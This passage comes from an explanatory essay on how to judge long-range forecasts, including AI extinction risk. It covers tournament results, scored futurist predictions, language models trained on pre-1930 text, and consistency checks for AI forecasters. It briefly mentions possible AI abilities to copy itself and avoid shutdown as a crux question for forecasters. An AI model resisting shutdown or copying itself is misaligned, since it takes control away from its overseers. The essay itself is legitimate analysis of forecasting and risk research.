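The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth of their group and 0.24% among the five experts in the top fifth of theirs. This is a reason to believe the lower numbers only if reciprocal scores can be trusted. The superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, which Hadshar suggests may be because they are a small community who often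 discuss forecasts together. Similarly, two copies of one AI model would earn excellent reciprocal scores whatever they believed about 2060.

### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

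Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules do well on questions about unlikely events that don't happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

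Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each assigned to the outcomes on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
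| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favors the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent, when all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The right ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

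Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the superforecasters expected less change in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

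#### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This record is therefore not evidence that good forecasters think the risk is either low or high.

It is weaker evidence that skill has no connection with those beliefs. If all 169 people entered the calculation, a correlation would have to be larger than about 1.96 ÷ √169, or 0.15, to count as significant. Luck on 38 questions also hides some of any real connection:

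observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is how strongly people's scores on these questions would correlate with their scores on another 38 questions of the same kind. If reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as only 0.14, and the institute would probably have missed it.

A person's accuracy on hydrogen prices may also reveal little about their judgment of AI, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. None was about whether an AI system would turn on people, or whether people could stop it. Even a strong correlation would only have shown that people who are good at three-year questions tend to hold a certain view about 2100, and a judge would still need a reason to think that their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

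The result is hard to reconcile with reciprocal scoring. People who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction, but people who were good at predicting events did not. The two measures can't both be good guides to whom to believe about 2100, unless the measure of accuracy on events is too noisy to show the same pattern.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

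In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

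The median skeptic initially estimated a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100, and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4, so some of that fall had little to do with the skeptics. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

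The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. The institute gives an example of how informative the better ones were. A skeptic at 1% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the skeptic will move to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, to 0.41%. These have to average out to the starting point:

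0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The same is true of the concerned side, and this explains why good cruxes are hard to find. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. If both sides thought it equally likely, the expected gap after it resolved would be at least as large as the gap today.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Skeptics would take such a finding seriously because they distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, and the concerned side would be reassured if testers found no such abilities. Near-term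 economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were poor cruxes.

The two sides agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned side 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned side started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Events by 2030 seem unlikely to show which starting point is better.

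One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. For policies like those, the choice between the two groups may not matter.

### Whether to defer to superforecasters on AI

The main reason to doubt superforecasters on this question is that they lack a good record of forecasting AI progress. A good record in the exact domain is the first of the stricter grounds for deference described earlier. People who have discussed AI with superforecasters complain that many knew little about it, though one tournament participant had a similar complaint about the worried experts.

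Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that good short-term forecasters learn to expect things to change more slowly than most people think, and that this habit may fail over decades. Tournaments can also reward the habit for a long time. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Throughout such a decade, a forecaster who says 0% each year will score better than one who correctly says 2%.

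Sempere adds that the choice of superforecasters matters. His own group, Samotsvety, also has an excellent record, but it expects more dramatic change from AI than the institute's superforecasters did. Deferring to the best forecasters therefore doesn't give a single number.

A defender of superforecasters can reply that critics are choosing the questions on which the experts did better. The groups tied over all 38 questions, and the superforecasters did better on climate technology. A judge worried about AI can fairly give more weight to questions about AI than to the price of hydrogen, but which group did better also depends on which AI questions the judge counts. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Expertise didn't always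 help, either. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that the tournament's superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and its experts by 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%.

In a later survey, a year of good forecasts about AI also did little to show whose view of the following decades was right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who made forecasts around the start of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. They predicted benchmark scores well. For example, their median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual best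 was 40.7%. But they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion. They also expected the public to worry about technology roughly three times as much as it did. On the benchmarks, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor by 2070. The superforecasters' answers show how much their errors about the pace of AI should matter.

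| Extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if such AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Superforecasters who admitted they had been wrong about the pace of AI progress would raise their estimate from about 0.2% to 1%. They might raise it further if such AI arrived long before 2070, since there would be more time for something to go wrong, and their figure for 2200 suggests that the extra time matters a lot. But when both groups assumed the same AI, the experts' estimate for 2100 was still six times as high. That remaining difference is about what such AI would do and whether people could control it, and the Olympiad result provides little evidence about either.

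The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One, which again tests forecasts of the pace of AI progress, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The institute will then be able to see whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate hold different views about extinction from those whose three-year forecasts were accurate, but the institute leaves open how much the answer should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

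## Forecasts checked after decades

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 won't resolve for a long time, but people made forecasts decades ago about years that have now passed. Apart from the climate projections described earlier, surprisingly few of these are useful as evidence. The best study covers two subjects over 25 years. Experts beat well-informed outsiders on one subject and only tied with them on the other.

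### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far a grantmaker could rely on its own long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser explains why he learned so little from old forecasts. He considered scoring some himself but decided the results would not be worth the effort. He then commissioned a study from other researchers, but that study was also hard to learn from.

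Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast is. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources the researchers found had figures only for other years.

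Hardly any of the forecasters stated a probability, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually no rival forecaster or simple rule to compare them with, so it is hard to tell a difficult forecast from an easy one. Few organizers seem to have planned to check the results, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard to be accurate.

### Scoring three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried a simpler approach. He asked a research group called Arb to score predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three are famous for their stories, so he wasn't choosing people who are remembered because they were right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction. In Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead are:

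| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, ignoring ambiguous ones | Share right if all ambiguous ones were wrong, or all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% or 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% or 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% or 39% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

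The scoring required a lot of guesswork. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Clarke wrote in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb counted this as right, and Karnofsky assumes Clarke meant business calls. Arb later lowered the prediction's difficulty rating to 3 out of 5, and Karnofsky disagrees.

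Those difficulty ratings are supposed to measure how far a prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. But Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right, compared with 47% overall. The difference could be chance, since only 24 difficult predictions had a clear result. It could also be hindsight, because a rater who knows that a prediction came true may be more inclined to rate it as difficult.

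People have drawn different conclusions from records like these. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, calls the writers neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky, who wanted to show that long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, thinks they did fine. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed other futurists and thinks their record is quite bad, according to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*. Without probabilities or a baseline, it is hard to say who is right. Getting 45% right is impressive if an informed person at the time would have given each prediction a 5% chance, and poor if they would have given it 60%.

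A forecaster can have useful ideas about the future and still be badly calibrated. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were right. Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90% to 95% confident. If so, their Brier score was between 0.45 and 0.50, about twice as bad as answering 50% to everything.

In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019, which allows a rare comparison of one person's accuracy at two horizons. Among his predictions for 2009, about as many were at least weakly true as were false. Among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The longer horizon is an obvious explanation, but his predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

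### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, asked some questions with a 25-year horizon as a sideline to his earlier research. The answers were known by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of the problems that Muehlhauser found, because the forecasters gave probabilities on fixed questions and the researchers could compare experts with non-experts.

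Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, each of 21 countries or groups would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would secede. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as proliferation experts because the subject was a large part of their work, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

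The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" forecaster assigns every question a probability equal to how often such events happened over that period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Subject | Horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
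| Nuclear proliferation | 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Meteorologists measure skill by how much lower a forecast's error is than that of the historical average. The same measure, with the base rate in place of the historical average, makes the decline easier to see. The proliferation experts' error was about 67% lower than the base rate's at 10 years and 50% lower at 25, while the non-experts' was about 33% and 20% lower. On borders, both groups' advantage fell from 36% at 10 years to 12% at 25. These percentages are rough because they come from rounded scores, but even the non-experts still did better than the base rate at 25 years.

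The proliferation experts were better than non-experts mainly at discrimination, which means telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Both groups were well calibrated. Knowing the subject did not help with border changes, where experts gave 37% to the changes that happened and non-experts 41%.

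One participant's reasoning from 1997 shows what the proliferation experts knew. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could learn most of what they need by asking whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. They also point out that the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. As with climate projections, forecasts seem to stay accurate over longer periods when people understand the mechanism.

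#### How much rests on three countries

Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, but a forecaster who was right about North Korea in 1997 gets credit at both 10 and 25 years. The experts' lead is therefore less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The experts still led when the researchers assumed that Iran had also built a bomb, and when they looked only at the countries that did build one.

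The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they concede that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". They also fitted a curve to the results at the three horizons and extended it, and found that the proliferation experts would still beat a constant 50% forecast after 100 years. But a constant 50% forecast is very easy to beat. Predicting that nothing would change scored 0.12 on proliferation at 25 years, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

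In the same study, averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. A simple average did slightly better at that range than a more sophisticated method designed to combine different people's information, although the sophisticated method did better at 5 and 10 years. Perhaps information that only some forecasters have matters less at long range, and most of the disagreement is noise.

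#### The same people on nuclear war

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That event is broader than the war the official is concerned with, but these forecasts are the closest thing the official has to a scored long-range record.

| Deadline | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
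| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one, so the experts scored better on the first two deadlines. If someone had used one between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 to the others' 0.73. Their lead on this question depends on a single outcome, which could have been luck.

The two groups nearly agree about 2047, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more accurate doesn't help with the later dates. But the forecasts also imply a probability for the years that remain. For the experts, the chance of nuclear use between 2022 and 2047, given none before, is roughly:

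(0.29 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.20

For the others it is (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or about 0.15. The group with the better record would therefore now be more worried. The difference means little, because people within each group disagreed widely. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so none could have answered 8%.

### Models that stop reading in 1913 or 1930

No AI forecaster has a 25-year record, but researchers can train one only on old texts and ask it about years that have since passed. A current model can't take this test because it has read what happened, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a study in which such an instruction left a 52% gap between the model's behavior and real ignorance.

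Several teams have built models whose training text ends at an early date. The table lists each model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the size of its training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | various dates from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
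| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Suppose researchers want to know how much of 1960 someone could have foreseen in 1930. They write several hundred yes-or-no questions with exact conditions, such as whether a given country will still have a king in 1960. They give each one to Talkie-1930 and record the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If these are 6% and 14%, the forecast is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.14), or 30%. Arunkumar and colleagues got judgments from their models in a similar way, using three wordings of each question and correcting for any general preference for one answer. The researchers could score the forecasts the same day, and could add questions about 1935, 1940 and 1950 to measure how quickly skill declines over longer horizons.

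FABench did something like this, but only over a few weeks, and tests of models with a built-in cutoff have also been short. ChronoGPT is a family of such models, with a separate cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers tested it on predicting the next day's share returns. After adjusting for risk, investing on its predictions did about as well as investing on those of a much larger modern model.

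Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT to read statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve, always choosing a version whose training had ended the year before. They added its readings to a statistical estimate of the current quarter's economic growth. Over 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, this increased the typical error by 2.6%. No model's readings reliably improved the estimates of growth or inflation, even when the model's training data was recent enough to cover the outcomes. The test could easily have missed a small benefit, and the original growth estimate was no more accurate than the average of past growth.

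None of these tests reaches even a year ahead, let alone decades. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM, mention forecasting in *A Language Model from 1913* only as a possible future use of such models. They measured how improbable the model rated descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it generally rated events after 1913 as more improbable. This helps check the model's training cutoff but doesn't test forecasting, because it doesn't compare events that happened with plausible ones that did not.

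### Leaks and weak models

A model with a 1930 cutoff is no use for the test if its training data covers 1960. Talkie-1930 correctly named the US president of 1936. TypewriterLM gave answers that referred to the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to library records that date a journal by the year of its first issue, which let much later volumes into the training data.

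Other leaks are harder to find. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes a collection of Polish texts that was meant to end in 1918. It drew partly on a library that classifies works by literary period, so translations made decades later got in. After extensive filtering, later text from that library still made up at least 0.04% of the collection's 3.1 billion words, or more than a million words, and possibly as much as 0.38%. Most of this is literature, which may reveal little about politics, but one history book would be enough to spoil many questions.

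Leaks can also come from the training that teaches a model to answer questions, because developers often use modern AI systems to write or grade the examples. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely to words from the old passages they were based on.

These models are also weak, largely because so little old text survives in digital form. By the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are enough for a model of under 3 billion parameters. TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated only 6% of a set of well-known events from before its cutoff, while Talkie-1930 managed 35%.

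*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer questions as people did between 1831 and 1930. Of the models tested, Talkie-1930 did best when scored on the probabilities it gave to real answers from the period. But historical models could not compete with commercial ones when they had to write answers. This is another reason to read a forecast from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" rather than from its written reasoning.

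Leaked information about later events makes a model's forecasts look better, and the model's own weakness makes them worse, so a middling score could reflect both. A bad score would be particularly hard to interpret, because 1960 may have been unforeseeable in 1930, or a better model might have foreseen much of it from the same texts.

### Hindsight and a single history

The people writing the questions also know what happened. Someone asked today for questions about 1930 to 1960 is more likely to think of the atomic bomb, the division of Germany and the independence of India than of something that seemed important in 1930 and came to nothing. If 80% of the resulting questions resolve "yes", a model that tends to say "yes" will seem better at forecasting than it is. The wording can also reveal what happened, since asking a 1930 model whether the US will drop a uranium bomb on Japan suggests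 that such a bomb may be possible and that the two countries may go to war.

Tetlock's questions don't have this problem because he wrote them before the events. Researchers testing a 1930 model could come close to avoiding it by asking the same question about every country in a 1930 atlas, such as whether its borders will change by 1960. They could also take questions from newspapers of the time, though many would be as vague as the forecasts that frustrated Muehlhauser.

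Even a large set of fair questions would cover only one history. The Second World War affected borders, trade, populations and governments all over the world, so a model that happened to predict a big war would be right about many things at once. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the formula used earlier for forecasters with correlated errors implies that 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about ten, independent ones. Using models with other cutoffs would help a little, but only four separate 30-year periods fit between 1900 and today.

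#### Scoring 0.64 without knowing the answers

Arunkumar and colleagues found that a model can also appear to have information it could not have had. They gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth than to one with weak growth. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

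Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and a version of ChronoGPT whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.64. Memorization might explain some of ChronoGPT's score, since its training data could have covered about 47 of the 100 quarters, but it still scored about 0.6 on the 53 later ones. Arunkumar and colleagues think such scores come from patterns in how models respond to dates, so the modern models' scores may not be strong evidence that they memorized the outcomes.

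Suppose, for example, that growth was strong in 4 of 10 quarters in one period and 7 of 10 in the next. A model that has no information about the economy but gives slightly higher probabilities of strong growth for later dates will rank the second period above the first. There are 11 × 9 = 99 ways to pair a strong quarter with a weak one. The model ranks 42 pairs correctly and 12 wrongly, and ties on 45. With each tie counted as half, its AUC is (42 + 22.5) ÷ 99, or 0.65.

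The score of 0.6 might also be luck, as its 95% confidence interval includes 0.5. Either way, a score of 0.64 by a 1930 model on questions about 1960 would not be enough to show that the model could forecast. The researchers compared each modern model with models that could not have learned the answers, and found that six of the seven modern models had some memory of the outcomes. They also shifted the dates of the outcomes to see how often a model would score as well by chance.

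A test of foresight needs similar checks. The 1930 model should beat a simple base rate, and it should do much worse when researchers match its answers to the wrong countries or dates. Researchers could also compare it with a 1913 model on the same questions, and they should suspect a leak if the 1930 model is far better on a few events and no better on the rest.

### From a 1930 model to a current one

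If a 1930 model passed these checks, that would show that some things about 1960 were predictable from what people had written by 1930. The result would be some evidence in the dispute between Reeves and Alexander over how chaotic the world is. A good score from such a weak model would suggest that a better forecaster could have done at least as well with the same texts. The checks would also show which subjects stay predictable the longest.

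Good forecasts from a 1930 model would not show that a current system has the same skill. Developers have trained current systems partly on people's ratings, which may affect how they answer questions that nobody will score soon. The years to 2060 could also be less predictable than those from 1930 to 1960, particularly if AI changes the world as much as its developers expect. Skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to nuclear war. Experts' knowledge, for example, helped them forecast nuclear proliferation but not borders. Researchers can score a 1930 model on wars between great powers, but the years from 1930 to 1960 contained only one world war, and no test on past events can include a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

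Researchers could learn more about stronger systems by training models of several sizes on the same set of old texts. If larger models did better on questions about 1931 but no better on those about 1960, a current system's superb one-year record would be little reason to trust its long-range forecast of 8%. Improvement at both horizons would be the best evidence so far that short-term skill carries over to long-range questions, though extrapolating from a model with 13 billion parameters to today's best would still be a big step.

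The official could also put the results of such a test into the earlier formula for w to choose how much weight to give the AI's forecast. Suppose the formula gave the 1930 model's 30-year forecasts about wars and alliances a weight of 0.2 against a simple base rate. Then 0.2 would be a reasonable starting weight for the AI's 8% forecast, and the official could raise it or leave it alone depending on the trend across model sizes. Nobody has measured this weight yet, and one test covering one 30-year period would leave it very uncertain.

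## Consistency checks on forecasts that have not resolved

An official can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent before any of the forecasts resolve. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that event A happens by 2050, a 15% chance that event B does, and a 25% chance that both do. Both can happen only if B happens, so the probability of both can't be higher than the probability of B. At least one of the three forecasts is therefore wrong.

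### A bet that cannot lose

Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its stated probability for that event. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on "both A and B" for $0.25, buys a ticket on B from it for $0.15, and so starts $0.10 ahead.

| What happens by 2050 | Bettor collects on B | Bettor pays on "both" | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
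| A and B | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| B only | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| A only, or neither | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a bettor can construct one exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. With 50 cents staked on each ticket, the profit here is $0.05. The smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent is the same size, because at least one forecast has to move by at least five percentage points.

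Another measure gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. In Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, the bettor trades in a market whose prices move with each bet. If a forecast p should be no higher than q but is, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 × log[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

Probabilities of 25% and 15% give a score of 0.016. A forecaster fails a check at 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

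That pass mark is too lenient for rare disasters. A forecaster who gives 2% to "both" and 1% to B scores only 0.0017 and passes, even though a budget based on the first number would be twice one based on the second. The forecaster would fail only if the 2% rose to about 4%.

### From chess positions to questions about 2028

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for models whose answers are too good for people to grade. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game if a position has no pawns and no castling, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Even a beginner could see the contradiction in another test, where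 Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning a position from a master-level game and recommended a rook move, then gave Black a 0% chance after that move.

The same tests exposed errors in forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule in 59% of the test cases. In 16%, its forecasts for successive years changed in an impossible direction, such as a world record getting worse over time. GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

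These models are now obsolete, and the simplest checks no longer reveal much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena contest, reports that most models it tested did very well on two basic consistency measures.

Paleka and colleagues expanded the method to ten checks and wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The table shows six of the checks. The first column of numbers gives GPT-4o's failure rate on each check for the 2028 questions. The other columns give the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across a range of forecasters, on questions that resolved in mid-2024. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

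| What the check requires | GPT-4o's failures, 2028 questions | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 49% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 37% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 7% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "Both" is within the limits set by A and B | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
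| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(both) | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) is the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chance of each | 35% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | not given | 0.62 | 0.49 |

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

The 0.92 correlation is less impressive than it looks. It is the highest of many, so it is probably partly due to luck, and the forecasters were versions of only eight language models. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The forecasters' error rates on a general academic exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined checks.

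Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer models that forecast the next day's share returns. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But a large difference in consistency can go with a small difference in accuracy. The least consistent model was about a hundred times as inconsistent as the most consistent one, while the worst Brier score was only about 10% higher than the best.

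All these correlations come from questions that resolved within days or months. They may not hold for long-horizon questions, where even a very consistent forecaster may have little information.

### Training forecasters to be consistent

Training made OpenForecaster, the small model trained on questions from news articles, a better forecaster, but it didn't improve every kind of consistency. Chandak and colleagues ran the ten checks before and after training, on questions resolving up to 2028. They measured violations by arbitrage, the profit a bettor could guarantee from the inconsistent forecasts. Violations fell by 75% on the check for the probability that two events both happen, but rose by 46% on the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The average across the ten checks fell by 15%. The paper's main text gives a 44% improvement, which doesn't match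 its detailed results.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy. For each ForecastBench question, a language model wrote related ones, including the opposite question and a nested series of broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately. A smaller model, trained to reduce both its Brier score and its inconsistencies, then read the whole group of forecasts with GPT-5.1's reasoning and revised each one. On 1,587 test questions, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%), and consistency violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the check.

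The comparisons in the same paper suggest that the forecasts' gain in consistency did not cause their gain in accuracy. The last column here covers the ladders, in which a narrower event should never be more likely than a broader one.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Full method, but with no penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −37% |
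| Full method, but without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest changes that make the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 instructed to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

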